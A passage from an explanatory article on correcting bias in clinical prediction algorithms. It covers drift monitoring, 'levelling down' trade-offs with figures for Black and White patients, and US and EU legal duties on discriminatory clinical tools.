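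A hospital also has to notice if a correction stops working. In the same study, an automatic monitor set to medium sensitivity detected 40 of 48 simulated increases in unfairness. It needed about 3,000 patients on average to detect an increase, and raised 27 false alarms.

### Levelling down

A correction can close a gap by making a tool worse for the group it served better, which is called levelling down. Suppose a tool finds 60 of 100 cases in Group A and 30 of 100 in Group B. Raising Group A's threshold until the tool finds only 30 cases there would make sensitivity equal, but the tool would miss 30 more sick people in Group A and find no more in Group B. Lowering Group B's threshold instead would find more cases in that group, but staff would have to follow up more people.

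Wang and colleagues report that separate thresholds often narrowed gaps by worsening error rates for all the groups compared. The published gaps, ratios and accuracy figures for boosted trees imply that reweighting reduced the false positive rate for Black patients from about 57% to 34–37%, and raised it for White patients from about 30% to within the same range. But sensitivity for Black patients fell from about 79% to roughly 60%, while for White patients it rose only from about 56% to roughly 60%.

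Whether this helps Black patients depends on what clinics do with the predictions. If a flag leads to stricter supervision, far fewer Black patients would face it unnecessarily. If it leads to counselling and transport, many Black patients who were about to drop out would lose that help. A fairness score that measures only the gap would be the same in both cases.

A correction levels down when it makes results worse for the better-served group without helping anyone else. This is harder to justify than a loss that benefits another group. In the simulated correction of the care-management programme, for example, the number of places was fixed, so giving one to a sicker patient meant taking it from someone else. The COVID-19 forecasting method that narrowed the gap between Black and White counties made predictions worse for everyone. Developers can expose such results by publishing each group's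 error rates before and after a correction, as well as the gap between groups.

### Legal duties

The main US rule on biased clinical tools is 45 CFR 92.210, which the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits health care organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care, including simple equations as well as AI. Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The care-management algorithm did not use race as an input, so a search for tools that do would have missed its racial bias, although the general ban would still apply.

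The rule does not forbid race as an input, but separate thresholds for each race would need careful legal review because patients with the same score would be treated differently. Roy and colleagues say that group-specific thresholds require explicit legal, ethical and clinical governance.

Since January 2025, a separate federal transparency rule has required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they tested the tools and checked them for fairness. In December 2025, the department proposed removing this requirement. By then, it had apparently announced no penalties for biased algorithms under section 92.210. It is unclear whether the department finalized the removal, or took any enforcement action under either rule, during 2026.

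The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. It also allows them, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which could help in countries where health records don't normally include ethnicity. For AI in medical devices that need outside approval, these duties start in August 2027 at the earliest, so regulators can't yet enforce them. For some other uses, including emergency triage, the duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.
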